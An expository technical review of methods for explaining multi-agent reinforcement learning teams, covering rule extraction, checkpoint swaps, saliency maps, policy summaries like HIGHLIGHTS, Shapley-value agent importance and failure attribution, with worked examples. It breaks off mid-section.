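The first multi-agent experiment used RWARE, a simulated warehouse. Two robots moved on an 11 by 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which were due for delivery at any time. Each robot saw the 7 by 7 cells around it and could go forward, turn left, turn right, or load and unload. Each delivered shelf earned a reward of 1. The researchers trained the robots with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

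The activation rate of the full rule sets rose from about 8% at the start of training to almost 30% at the end, and levelled off before the return did. Nearly all of the visible improvement came from the loading action. The rates for the three movement actions stayed almost constant, probably because movements can replace one another (three left turns make a right turn), while no other action can replace loading. Conditions about shelves due for delivery became more common in the rules during training, and the share of conditions about delivery points fell from 25% to 20%.

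Conditions about the other robot mattered least, since scrambling their values lowered the activation rate less than scrambling what the robot was carrying or where the shelves were. The researchers suggest leaving the other robot out of the vocabulary to make the rules simpler. This is sensible for a shorter description of what a robot does, but risky for explaining why its actions work, because scrambling tests how much a rule depends on a condition, not how much the robot's success depends on its partner.

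In the second experiment, Simple Adversary, two cooperating agents try to stay close to a goal while keeping an opponent away from it. There are two landmarks, and only the cooperating agents know which is the goal. The activation rates for all of the cooperating agents' actions rose together. The opponent's rates for moving up and down fell to zero partway through training. The landmarks were often almost level with each other, and the opponent had largely stopped moving vertically, so the zero rates reflect a lack of examples as much as a failure of the rules.

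In the warehouse, the semantic distance between the two robots fell during training for every action except turning right, so they came to behave more alike. The syntactic distance did not fall significantly. In Simple Adversary, the semantic distance between the opponent and the cooperating agents was very high, as expected from their opposing goals, but the distance between the two cooperating agents was almost as high. Veronese and colleagues think these two had divided the work, for example by each covering a different landmark.

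Testing whether behaviour has settled therefore requires comparing each agent with its own earlier checkpoints, because a stable team can still have a large distance between partners. If A always goes at the aisle and B always waits, their distance in that situation is 1, but neither agent's behaviour is changing. The distance between partners helps to decide whether one explanation can serve for both. In these experiments, the distances between agents also kept changing after the return had levelled off, so a summary of who does what could have gone out of date while the return was flat.

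### What rules are worth if they match under a third of actions

A rate of almost 30% seems low for rules that are supposed to explain a policy, and the definition makes it hard to interpret. The paper calculates the rate for a whole rule set by adding up the rates for the actions or for the individual rules. This sum can exceed 1, so it is not a share of decisions. If the reported figure is a sum over four actions, the average action matches in only about 7.5% of cases. If it is an average, the rules recover almost 30% of the robot's choices, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four actions.

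The activation rate counts only the actions that the agent took and does not penalise wrong recommendations. Suppose the rules match 30 of 100 decisions. If they make a recommendation in only 35 of the 100 situations, they are right 86% of the time when they apply, and the explanation is incomplete but usable. If they make one recommendation in all 100, they are wrong 70% of the time. The activation rate is the same in both cases. For the same reason, the single rule "always go forward" would score 100% for going forward. Anyone who uses these rules should therefore also report how often a recommendation is correct.

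Rules for loading may well pass such a test even if rules for turning fail it. When Veronese and colleagues applied the final rules to other warehouses, with up to 80 shelves on a larger grid, the rules generally matched the robots' behaviour less well, but the match stayed fairly high for loading. A cautious engineer would use the rules to explain when the robots load, but not why they move as they do.

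The two distances are also less reliable when the rules capture only part of a policy, because the distance between two checkpoints may then come from the search for rules rather than from a change in the agent. A simple control is to learn rules twice from the same checkpoint, using different trajectories, and measure the distance between the two sets. Only distances clearly above this level indicate a real change. The direct measure $W$ doesn't have this problem, but it gives no verbal description of what has changed.

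### Swapping checkpoints to find the cause

Once a change is established, the next thing to find out is which agent brought it about. Engineers can do this by mixing old and new checkpoints and running the combinations in a simulator. Take the aisle payoffs again. At the first checkpoint, A always goes and B's probability of going, $q$, is 0.1. At the second, A always waits and $q$ is 0.6. The four combinations give A these expected returns:

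| | Old B ($q=0.1$) | New B ($q=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old A (goes)** | 3.5 | −4.0 |
| **New A (waits)** | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A's return has fallen from 3.5 to 1.2. If the engineers replace B first, A's return falls by 7.5, and replacing A then raises it by 5.2. If they replace A first, its return falls by 3.3, and replacing B then raises it by 1.0. Both orders give the same total loss of 2.3, but they lead to opposite explanations. In the first, B caused a large loss and A recovered most of it by adapting. In the second, A made a mistake and B's change slightly reduced the resulting loss.

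Both accounts are calculated correctly. A's return depends on how the two robots' policies work together, so part of the change comes from their combination, not from either robot alone. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley value, the rule for dividing credit that Beechey and Şimşek apply to features. B's share is −3.25 and A's is +0.95, which is a fair division but does not describe what happened.

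If the checkpoints in between show that B began to go more often while A was still going, the first story matches what happened. If both changed gradually, engineers can run the swap between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and add up the results, which makes the choice of order matter less. In this example, the two orders give B shares that differ by 8.5. If both robots change in ten equal steps, the difference shrinks to 0.85.

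The same test shows that the team's total expected return can stay almost constant even when the robots exchange roles. B's expected return rises from 0.8 to 3.0 as A's falls, so the sum moves only from 4.3 to 4.2.

The test requires sampling for large teams, because $N$ agents have $2^N$ combinations of old and new checkpoints, which is over a thousand for ten agents. Some combinations also pair versions of agents that never trained together, and these may get into situations that neither has learned to handle. A very bad result for old A with new B may then come from the pairing itself rather than from anything that happened during the team's training.

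### Showing the change to people

Numbers can establish that a policy has changed, but a person may still want to see how. An older way to show this is the saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's raw action scores $\pi_u$ changed:

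$$S=\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\right\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the sequence of frames up to the present and $I'$ is the same sequence with the region blurred in the latest frame. The researchers applied this to checkpoints ten million frames apart, always using frames from games that fully trained agents had played. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents concentrated on the shield in front of their ship and seemed to fire without aiming, while later ones picked out individual targets.

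Greydanus and colleagues report a result that is relevant to any agent that has learned with a fixed partner. While setting up its winning shot, a strong Pong agent ignored almost everything except its own paddle, even the ball. They concluded that it had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because its computer opponent was entirely predictable. An explanation of that shot would be true only for games against that opponent.

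Saliency maps make it easy to invent a convincing explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used them in reinforcement learning and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

Later work has tried to meet this objection. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024) measured attention throughout training instead of inspecting single images. In three variants of Pong, successful agents began to attend to their own paddle only late, at about the time their scores rose. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of an object's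 pixels, such as those of the ball, and track these totals across checkpoints. Because they use the same inputs at every checkpoint, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, test whether the agents' behaviour agrees with the totals, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

For a team, this last feature is useful because it isolates what has changed in robot A, but it also means that A's saliency maps stay exactly the same if only robot B changes, even when the reason for A's behaviour has gone. All of these saliency studies concern single agents, and none measures that kind of change.

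Disagreement summaries come closer to showing the effects of a change. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, designed them to help people choose between two agents, but they could also be used to compare an old and a new checkpoint of the same agent. The first agent plays while the second outputs, at each step, the action it would have taken. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent play on for a few steps, records the result, and returns to the point of disagreement. The agents then swap roles, because each one leads the game into different situations.

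To select the clips that a person will see, the program ranks disagreements by how far apart they lead:

$$\text{importance}=\left|V(s_1)-V(s_2)\right|$$

The states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are where the two agents end up. $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, with each agent's estimates rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two cars that overtake on different sides and end up in the same place therefore get a score of zero.

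Amitai and Amir tested disagreement summaries on 74 people, who had to pick the better of two agents in the game Frogger. In all three comparisons, people chose correctly significantly more often with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that summarises each agent separately. In a second study, 45 people had to say how simulated drivers differed. Disagreement summaries were significantly better in one comparison, though mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for one driver happened to be misleading. People were no more confident with one method than with the other, and showed no clear preference.

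The method requires action values and a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it compares only two policies at a time. When applying it to a learning team, engineers must also choose which version of B to pair with the two versions of A. Using the old B shows how A's change would have worked before B adapted, while using the new B shows whether the change makes sense now. In the aisle, the two summaries would lead to opposite recommendations. Old value estimates may also be wrong for the new B, so it is safer to rank the clips by returns from fresh simulations.

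### Explaining the behaviour or the change

The choice between explaining a stable behaviour and explaining the change itself is best made separately for each kind of decision. A team can have settled on when to load shelves while still learning who goes first at the aisle. A decision can be explained as stable behaviour if the agent's choice in that situation has stayed the same over several checkpoints, and if swapping in its partners' recent checkpoints doesn't change which action is best. The second condition is necessary because agent A may keep going first at the aisle after a change in agent B's behaviour has made that a bad choice.

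If a decision fails either condition, engineers can explain what has changed. For the aisle, they might write, "A used to go first because B nearly always waited. B then began to go in 60% of encounters, which made going worse for A, and A now waits." They have to confirm from the intermediate checkpoints that B changed first, and use the swap test to measure how much worse going became for A. If the robots keep exchanging roles, the explanation should also include the length of each cycle.

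Later learning can't falsify an account of what changed between two saved checkpoints, but it can make the account useless for predicting what A will do. Deciding when to withdraw an explanation that people are already using is a separate matter. Such an account also requires old copies of the agents, so if the team learns continuously, engineers have to start saving copies before anyone asks for an explanation.

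## Scoring which decisions and which agents matter most

Even a team whose behavior has settled makes far more decisions than anyone can review. Two robots that each choose an action every second make more than 57,000 choices in an eight-hour shift, and most of these hardly affect the result. Some importance scores identify the decisions that do. Others identify important agents, because a team can depend heavily on one member even if none of that member's decisions stands out.

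### Picking out moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the algorithm from which much later work on summaries starts. They call a state important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of future reward:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For a self-driving car, the decision whether to take a motorway exit scores high because missing the exit means a long detour. A choice between two city streets that get the car to its destination at the same time scores close to zero.

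The program runs simulations of the agent, calculates this gap at every step, and saves a fixed number of clips. Once the summary is full, a new state's clip replaces the clip with the smallest gap only if the new state's gap is larger. A viewer learns little from a single frame, so each clip also includes the steps around the important one. In experiments with the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir chose five clips of 40 steps each from 50 simulated games, with ten steps in each clip coming after the important moment. After choosing a state, the program skipped the next 50, which kept the clips from overlapping.

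The five largest gaps may all come from the same kind of moment, such as a narrow escape from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares a new state with the most similar state in the summary, instead of with the least important one. *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains that this allows less important but different states to stay in the summary. Suppose a full summary contains a ghost chase with a score of 9 and a power pellet with a score of 4, and the program finds another chase with a score of 8. The basic algorithm would drop the pellet, while the variant compares the two chases and rejects the new one. However, the variant would also reject a completely new kind of moment with a score of 6 if its nearest match happened to be the chase, even though that moment is more important than the pellet and resembles nothing in the summary.

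Amir and Amir tested whether the clips help people judge agents. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and the agents then averaged about 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the comparison between the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant improved on the basic algorithm in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, but not significantly in the others. People in that experiment chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident.

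These results concern a single agent in a stationary game, where the ghosts chased Pac-Man with a fixed probability of 80% and otherwise moved randomly. The experiments also measured whether people could pick the better agent, which they may be able to do even if they can't predict what it will do next.

### What the gap leaves out

Amir and Amir point out that their score depends on the worst available action, which a competent agent might never consider. A car on an empty road can always steer into the barrier, so nearly every moment of the drive gets a high score. A common alternative is the gap between the best and second-best actions. Amitai and Amir used it in the HIGHLIGHTS summaries they compared with their own method. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used it for Pac-Man but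 kept the original score for highway driving. This gap can also miss important decisions. If a car can avoid a pedestrian equally well by swerving left or right, the gap is zero, even though braking too late would be fatal.

A large gap also identifies only the states where the choice of action matters. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that high-scoring Pac-Man states were mostly right next to food or close to a ghost, which are not necessarily states the agent should aim for. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that clips chosen by the largest gap tend to show an agent at its best. The paper proposes further criteria so that people also learn about an agent's limitations.

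Finally, the importance values come from the agent itself. A poorly trained agent may not recognise a dangerous state, in which case the summary omits it. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents. When a team is learning, even good agents can misjudge importance, because their estimates take time to catch up with changes in their partners.

### The aisle at three stages of learning

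The encounter at the aisle drops out of this kind of summary and later returns as robot B learns to go more often. When B's probability of going, $q$, is 0.3, robot A's score is only 0.1, too low to enter a full summary whose least important clip scores 2.

This low score is correct in one sense, because A has almost nothing to gain by switching actions. But the stakes are still high, because waiting is better for A by 12 if B goes, and going is better by 5 if B waits. These differences nearly cancel out when A must choose without knowing B's action. Engineers can prevent this cancellation by calculating the size of the gap for each of B's actions before averaging, which gives $12q+5(1-q)=5+7q$.

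| B's probability of going | Value to A of going | Value to A of waiting | Gap between the values | Average of the separate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | −4.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

Averaging the separate gaps keeps the aisle in the summary throughout. A big difference between the two scores also suggests that A is struggling because it can't predict B. If A knew B's action in advance at $q=0.3$, it would earn 4.1 per encounter instead of 0.6. The averaged score needs a value for each combination of actions, which engineers have to get from a centralised critic or a simulator.

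Amir and Amir note that HIGHLIGHTS selects clips while the agent is acting, so engineers could build it into training with no additional overhead. Their summaries come from fully trained agents, however, and the scores of saved clips would go out of date in a team that is still learning. Suppose the program saves the aisle clip at $q=0.1$ with a score of 3.3. When $q$ reaches 0.3, the clip still has its old score and can keep out decisions that now matter more. By $q=0.6$ it shows A going, which has become the wrong choice. Engineers therefore need to recalculate the scores of all saved clips at each checkpoint, or start the summary again.

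### Moments that matter to a team

HIGHLIGHTS ranks the decisions of one agent. To rank moments for a team, engineers could calculate the gap between each agent's best and worst actions and take the largest, add up all those gaps, or calculate one gap between the best and worst joint actions. Each agent's own gap assumes that the others act as they currently do. The three scores can differ widely, and the table compares them for constructed situations in which all agents share the same reward.

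| Situation | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Gap between joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot makes a choice worth 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Five robots make separate choices, each worth 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Three robots must lift a load together to earn 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Two robots both do a job worth 10 that either could do alone | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Scoring by the largest gap ranks the five robots below the single robot, although the five have nearly four times as much at stake. Adding the gaps corrects this but counts the load three times, because each robot's gap is the same 10. Sums generally favour situations with many agents. Both scores miss the job that either of two robots could do, because neither robot's choice matters while the other is working.

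The joint score gives the amount at stake in all four rows, but it doesn't show whose decision it was. It also depends on the team's worst possible joint action, which gets worse and less likely as the team grows. With ten robots, there may be some joint action that ends in a pile-up at almost any moment. Finding the worst one also takes a lot of computation, because the number of joint actions multiplies with every robot added.

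For the aisle, the joint score is 27 whatever $q$ is, because the best total reward is 7 and the worst is −20. The encounter would always be in the summary, but the score wouldn't reveal that A's best action had reversed. It is sensible to use the joint score to find the important moments and the individual gaps to find which agents had a real choice. Neither describes how the agents divide the work, so some team summaries start from completed tasks instead.

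Agents with separate rewards add a problem of scale. If the designer multiplies all of B's rewards by 100, B's best policy stays the same, but its gaps become 100 times larger and its decisions fill the summary. One remedy is the rescaling that Amitai and Amir used for their disagreement summaries:

$$Q'=\frac{Q-\min Q}{\max Q-\min Q}$$

Here the minimum and maximum cover all states and actions of that agent. For teammates, this rescaling can hide which decisions matter, because it gives every agent the same range, even one whose decisions hardly affect anything. It is also sensitive to extremes. If A's values run from −10 to 5, a gap of 3.3 becomes 0.22, but if a rare accident with a value of −1,000 extends the range, the same gap becomes 0.003. When the agents work towards a common goal, engineers can avoid rescaling by measuring every decision by its effect on the team's total return.

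### Taking one agent away

A direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove it and see how much the team's reward falls. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, build on an older form of this idea, the difference reward:

$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i})$$

$G(z)$ is the performance of the whole team and $G(z_{-i})$ is its performance without agent $i$. The difference between them measures how much the team would lose if the agent dropped out, but it can be a poor way to share credit. Suppose two agents together earn a reward of 10, and either could have earned it alone. Removing one changes nothing, so each agent gets a score of 0. If the job takes both of them, removing either one loses the whole reward, so each gets 10. The scores add up to 0 in the first case and 20 in the second, although the team earned 10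 in both.

Shapley values always share out the full amount. The agents join the team one at a time, in every possible order, and each agent's value is the average increase in reward when it joins. In the formula, $v(S)$ is the reward that a coalition $S$ of agents can earn, and $n$ is the number of agents:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

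If either agent alone is enough, the first to join adds 10 and the second adds nothing. If the job takes both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 10. In both cases, each agent's average over the two joining orders is 5.

| | Either agent is enough | The job takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with both agents | 10 | 10 |
| Reward with only one agent | 10 | 0 |
| Removal score of each agent | 0 | 10 |
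| Shapley value of each agent | 5 | 5 |

Engineers therefore can't tell substitutes from complements using Shapley values alone, which matters if they need to know whether the warehouse can manage while one robot is being repaired. With two agents, they can subtract what each earns alone from what the pair earns together, which gives $10-10-10=-10$ for the substitutes and $10-0-0=10$ for the complements. They can also distinguish the two cases by reporting removal scores alongside Shapley values.

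In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) tested Shapley values on trained teams. In one environment, three predators chased a prey. When the researchers gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the faster predators had higher Shapley values and made more catches.

A more useful result came from Harvest, a game in which six agents collect apples and have to avoid stripping the trees completely, because a bare tree stops producing. One agent had a Shapley value close to zero. The researchers watched the games and saw it wander around without picking any apples. When they deactivated it, the team's total reward stayed at about 450, so the team could do without this agent, as its score had indicated. Heuillet and colleagues suggest that training only five agents might be enough. Their test doesn't settle this, because they removed the sixth agent after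 the team had been trained. Five agents that had learned without a sixth might have developed different policies.

They also calculated the Shapley values every 1,000 episodes during training. At episode 2,000, the rewards became less equal, although the average Shapley value did not fall. The individual values showed that one agent was contributing less than the others. This is a practical way to monitor a team as it learns, as long as people understand that each set of values describes a single checkpoint.

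### What takes the place of a missing agent

Most simulators can't remove an agent in the middle of a run, so something has to act in its place. Heuillet and colleagues tried having the missing agent do nothing, act at random, or take the actions of another agent still on the team. The choice of replacement can reverse the agents' ranking. Suppose A always goes at the aisle and B always waits, and together they earn 7. Each removal score below is 7 minus what the pair earns with the replacement.

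| What the missing robot does | Score of A, which goes | Score of B, which waits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (waits) | 7 | 0 |
| Goes or waits at random, with equal probability | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Copies the other robot's action | 7 | 27 |

If the replacement does nothing, B seems useless, because a robot that waits is already doing nothing. If the replacement acts at random, B is the more important robot, because it avoids the jam. Removing B from the warehouse would give a third answer, because A would still earn its 5 and the team would lose only the 2 that B earns.

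Each score measures something different, and an explanation has to specify what. For example, "B contributes nothing" is true if B stands still when it fails, but badly wrong if B drives around unpredictably.

In Harvest, the choice of replacement made a large difference. Shapley values based on idle agents differed from those based on copied actions by 73.1 reward units on average, while values based on random and copied actions differed by only 20.5. Heuillet and colleagues prefer idle replacements because random movement disrupts the game, for instance when an agent strips a tree. They attribute the lower Shapley values they got with the other replacements to this disruption. Another likely cause is that agents moving at random may pick some apples, while idle agents pick none. Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus what the team earns when every agent is replaced, so any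 apples the replacements pick lower that sum.

### The cost of checking every coalition

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ agents requires the reward of each of the $2^n$ possible coalitions, which is 32 coalitions for five agents and more than a million for 20. Because most environments are partly random, each coalition also has to play many episodes.

Heuillet and colleagues therefore sample $M$ random coalitions for each agent and run each one with and without that agent, which takes $2Mn$ episodes for $n$ agents. With $M=1{,}000$ and five agents, that is 10,000 episodes, which took about ten hours on an ordinary six-core processor. When the predators were equally fast, the sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average. When their speeds differed, the difference was 8% for two predators but 53% for the slowest. The slowest predator's value was close to zero, so even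 a small absolute error was a large percentage.

Estimating Shapley values from sampled coalitions requires drawing the coalitions with the right probabilities. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. If a program instead includes each agent with probability one half, nearly all coalitions sampled from a large team contain about half the agents, and the average estimates a different measure, the Banzhaf value. To avoid this, a program can draw the size uniformly at random and then draw a random coalition of that size.

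Mahjoub and colleagues use a much cheaper score. At each step they copy the environment once for every agent. In each copy one agent does nothing while the others act normally, and the score is the average loss of immediate reward:

$$\text{importance}_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t-r^t_{-i}\right)$$

Here $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward when agent $i$ does nothing, and $T$ is the number of steps. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. For a team of 20, computing exact Shapley values took about two hours for a single step.

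The researchers compared both measures with each agent's true individual reward, which was available in their two test environments but hidden from the agents during training. These were the warehouse simulation RWARE and a foraging game in which agents of different levels have to combine their strength to collect food. The lower-compute score correlated strongly with both the Shapley values and the true rewards, although Shapley values ranked the agents somewhat more consistently. When the researchers fixed the agents' levels at 1, 2 and 3, the lower-compute score ranked them correctly.

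They also used the score to look for reasons some training methods fail. In the foraging game, MAA2C did better than MAPPO, and its agents were more equal in importance. Agents that shared one set of network weights also contributed more equally, and performed better, than agents with separate networks. Equal contributions make sense in this game because each episode assigns the levels at random. But these comparisons come from single training runs, and unequal contributions may be a symptom of poor learning rather than its cause.

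Although the score correlates with true rewards, it can mislead in some tasks because it covers only the immediate reward. A robot that clears a path ten steps before a delivery gets no credit for that delivery, and a robot that helps by standing still gets no credit either. In one StarCraft-like battle, according to Mahjoub and colleagues, the best strategy requires some soldiers to die early. They can't add to the team's reward after that, so their average importance is low even though the team needs their sacrifice. The researchers also acknowledge that an idle agent may still block the others, and copying the environment for every agent takes a lot of memory.

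### Learning which agents the team can spare

Delayed effects are easier to catch if a program looks at whole episodes. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called EMAI, which trains a masking agent for each agent in the original team. At every step, the masking agent decides whether to replace that agent's action with a random one. Masking agents earn a bonus for every action they replace, but they also have to keep the team's return close to its normal level, which the researchers estimate from 500 episodes. They therefore learn to replace actions that hardly matter at that moment. The less likely a masking agent is to replace an action, the more important the action is.

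To test the scores, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of the highest-ranked agent at every step and compared the effect with that of randomising an agent picked by chance:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{|R_e-R_o|}{|R_r-R_o|}$$

$R_o$ is the team's normal reward, $R_e$ is its reward when the method picks the agent, and $R_r$ is its reward when the agent is picked at random. A value of 1 means that the method is no better than a random pick. EMAI had the highest fidelity in all seven tasks, which covered StarCraft battles, simulated football and simple navigation, and beat the other methods by between 11% and 118%. In the largest battle, with 27 agents, the other methods scored close to or below 1.

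This test favours EMAI because it uses the same kind of disruption that the masking agents trained on. The researchers' other tests are more independent. When they added noise to the observations of the highest-ranked agent, the team's reward in one football task fell by 4.45 with EMAI and by at most 3.45 with the other methods. They also tried to improve teams by replacing the top-ranked agent's action with one recorded in a similar situation during a successful episode. In the same football task, this raised the reward by 1.44 with EMAI, while the best of the other methods raised it by only 0.07 and one lowered it. The gains were less certain in other tasks. In one navigation task, for example, the average gain was 0.72 with a standard deviation of 1.11.

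Chen and colleagues also showed 36 people replays with the important agents marked. Three quarters found EMAI's choices closer to their intuition than those of the other methods, and 58% thought EMAI's choices helped to identify flaws in the strategy. But agreement with intuition is weak evidence of accuracy, because the strategies that need explaining are often counterintuitive.

For the two agents that can each earn 10 alone, EMAI's masking agents should learn to disrupt exactly one, because disrupting one earns a bonus and loses no reward, while disrupting both may lose the 10. EMAI would then rate one agent as dispensable and the other as important, although the two are interchangeable, and chance during training may determine which agent gets which rating. If the job takes both agents, EMAI should rate both as important. It can therefore distinguish complements from substitutes, but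 a low score doesn't prove that an agent contributes less than its partner. Repeating the training with different random seeds would reveal that two agents are interchangeable, because their ratings should swap in some runs.

The masking agents learn with the original team's policies fixed, so their scores may be wrong once the team changes. Engineers can check this without retraining by running the fidelity test on a new checkpoint. If the result falls towards 1, the old masking agents are no longer better than chance at identifying which agents matter.

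### Finding the step that made a run fail

Average scores do little to explain why one particular run failed. Heuillet and colleagues say that their Shapley values can't explain a single episode or action. The question of why a run failed now also arises for teams of language-model agents, in which models take roles such as planner, researcher and checker and send each other written messages. Their logs are readable, but finding the message where things went wrong can take a person a lot of work.

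*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an early benchmark for automating this work, tests how well a language model can identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly halve the log, keeping the half it judges to contain the mistake.

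Reading everything at once gives the model the full context, but it has to find one error in a long text. Going step by step keeps each judgement small, but a single false alarm ends the search too early. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it has only about a 14% chance of reaching an error at step 40. Halving requires just six judgements for a log of 64 steps. But if each is right 90% of the time, all six are right in only about 53% of cases, and the search cannot recover from a wrong turn. (These calculations assume that the judgements are independent.)

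It is also not always clear which error is decisive. Suppose a research agent looks up a company's revenue for the wrong year at step 4, and a checking agent approves the figure at step 7. Correcting either step would have saved the run. Blaming the earlier step means blaming the research agent, although the checker may be easier to improve. Now suppose the research agent finds the wrong figure and another agent separately converts it into the wrong currency. Correcting one of these errors still leaves a wrong answer, so neither counts as decisive in a test that changes one step at a time. The same problem gives two interchangeable agents a removal score of zero. The remedy is to correct both steps together.

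Engineers can test a suspected error by correcting it and running the rest of the task again. One successful rerun proves little, because language models' outputs are usually partly random and the agents might have succeeded without the correction. If they succeed in 40% of reruns without the correction and in 90% with it, the error clearly mattered. For a fair comparison, the reruns have to use the same model versions, instructions and search results as the failed run, so engineers need to save these along with the log.

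## Building one summary of a whole team

Importance scores pick out moments and agents, but they don't show how a team divides its work. Someone planning around a group of robots wants to know which robot does which task, which tasks they do together, and in what order. Several methods build this kind of summary from recorded episodes. Each leaves out most of what the robots did, so a reader needs to know what it omits.

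### The most probable course of an episode

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents an early method. In its main example, one flying robot and two ground robots carry out a rescue mission. Rescuing the victim requires the flying robot and one ground robot, and removing an obstacle requires both ground robots. Any robot can put out the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it.

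The method first reduces each state to a set of yes-or-no features that a person chooses, in this case whether each robot has detected and whether it has completed each of the three tasks. Three robots with six features each have $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible combinations, but the trained team reached only 63 of them. While the robots act, the program counts how often each joint action and next state follow each state. These counts produce a network of 63 states and 577 transitions, which is still far too large for a person to read.

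The program then looks for the most probable path from the start to a state in which the team has completed every task. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so a path with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 (product 0.27) is more probable than one with 0.5 and 0.5 (product 0.25). Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path through a network, but it adds lengths instead of multiplying them. The program therefore gives a transition with probability $p$ the length $-\log p$, which makes the shortest path the most probable one.

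Finally, the program follows this path, which has eight states in the example, and notes who completes which task. If several robots complete the same task in the same step, it counts them as having cooperated. The summary is a small chart:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flying robot** | rescues victim | | fights fire |
| **Ground robot 1** | | removes obstacle | |
| **Ground robot 2** | rescues victim | removes obstacle | |

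Boggess and colleagues tried the method on rescue, foraging and warehouse tasks with up to 19 robots, and it produced every chart within a second. For five rescue robots, it reduced 839 states to a path of 24 states, and then to a chart with four columns.

They also showed 116 people either charts or animations of the same most probable path. On average, people answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. They rated the chart significantly higher only for completeness, not for understanding, satisfaction, trust or the other three qualities. The statistical test seems to have treated the 464 answers as independent, although each person gave four. This overstates the certainty of the result, but such a large difference would probably remain significant under a stricter test. Because both formats showed the same path, the study didn't test whether that path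 described the team well.

The most probable single path may not show what a team usually does. Suppose robot A goes first at the aisle in 60% of episodes, but the robots arrive there by six different routes, each in 10% of episodes. In the other 40%, they always arrive by the same route and robot B goes first. The most probable path has B going first, although A usually does. Engineers can avoid this problem by making a chart for every episode and reporting the most frequent chart, along with how often it occurs.

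A path can also combine pieces of different episodes. Boggess and colleagues call their network sound because every transition in it occurred at least once, but a whole path through it may never have occurred. The risk is greatest if the policies change during data collection. Suppose the robots pass three aisles in each episode, and learning twice changes which robot goes first during the recording, after equal numbers of episodes.

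| Stage of recording | Aisle 1 | Aisle 2 | Aisle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A first | A first | B first |
| Middle | A first | B first | A first |
| Late | B first | A first | A first |

A goes first at each aisle in two thirds of the episodes. If the simplified states record that the robots have passed an aisle but not who went first, the program assigns a probability of $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, to A going first at every aisle. Each of the three patterns that occurred gets only about 15%, so the summary would present a plan that the team never followed. Engineers should collect the data from one checkpoint and confirm that the resulting chart matches at least some real episodes. Comparing the chart with real episodes is useful even with frozen policies, because the chosen features may leave out something the robots respond to.

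### Drawing which task comes before which

A single path puts all tasks in one order, even if the order of some of them is due to chance. It also requires a record of the joint state, but robots that act on local observations may have no shared clock. For such teams, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses a Hasse diagram, a graph in which an arrow from A to C means that A comes before C. If no route along the arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. Saulières describes an earlier, similar summary for a single agent, which partially orders the landmarks the agent tries to reach.

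The program first uses rewards and changes of state to list the tasks each agent completed. Suppose agent 1 does A and then C, agent 2 does B and then C, and agent 3 does only D. The program builds the diagram one agent at a time:

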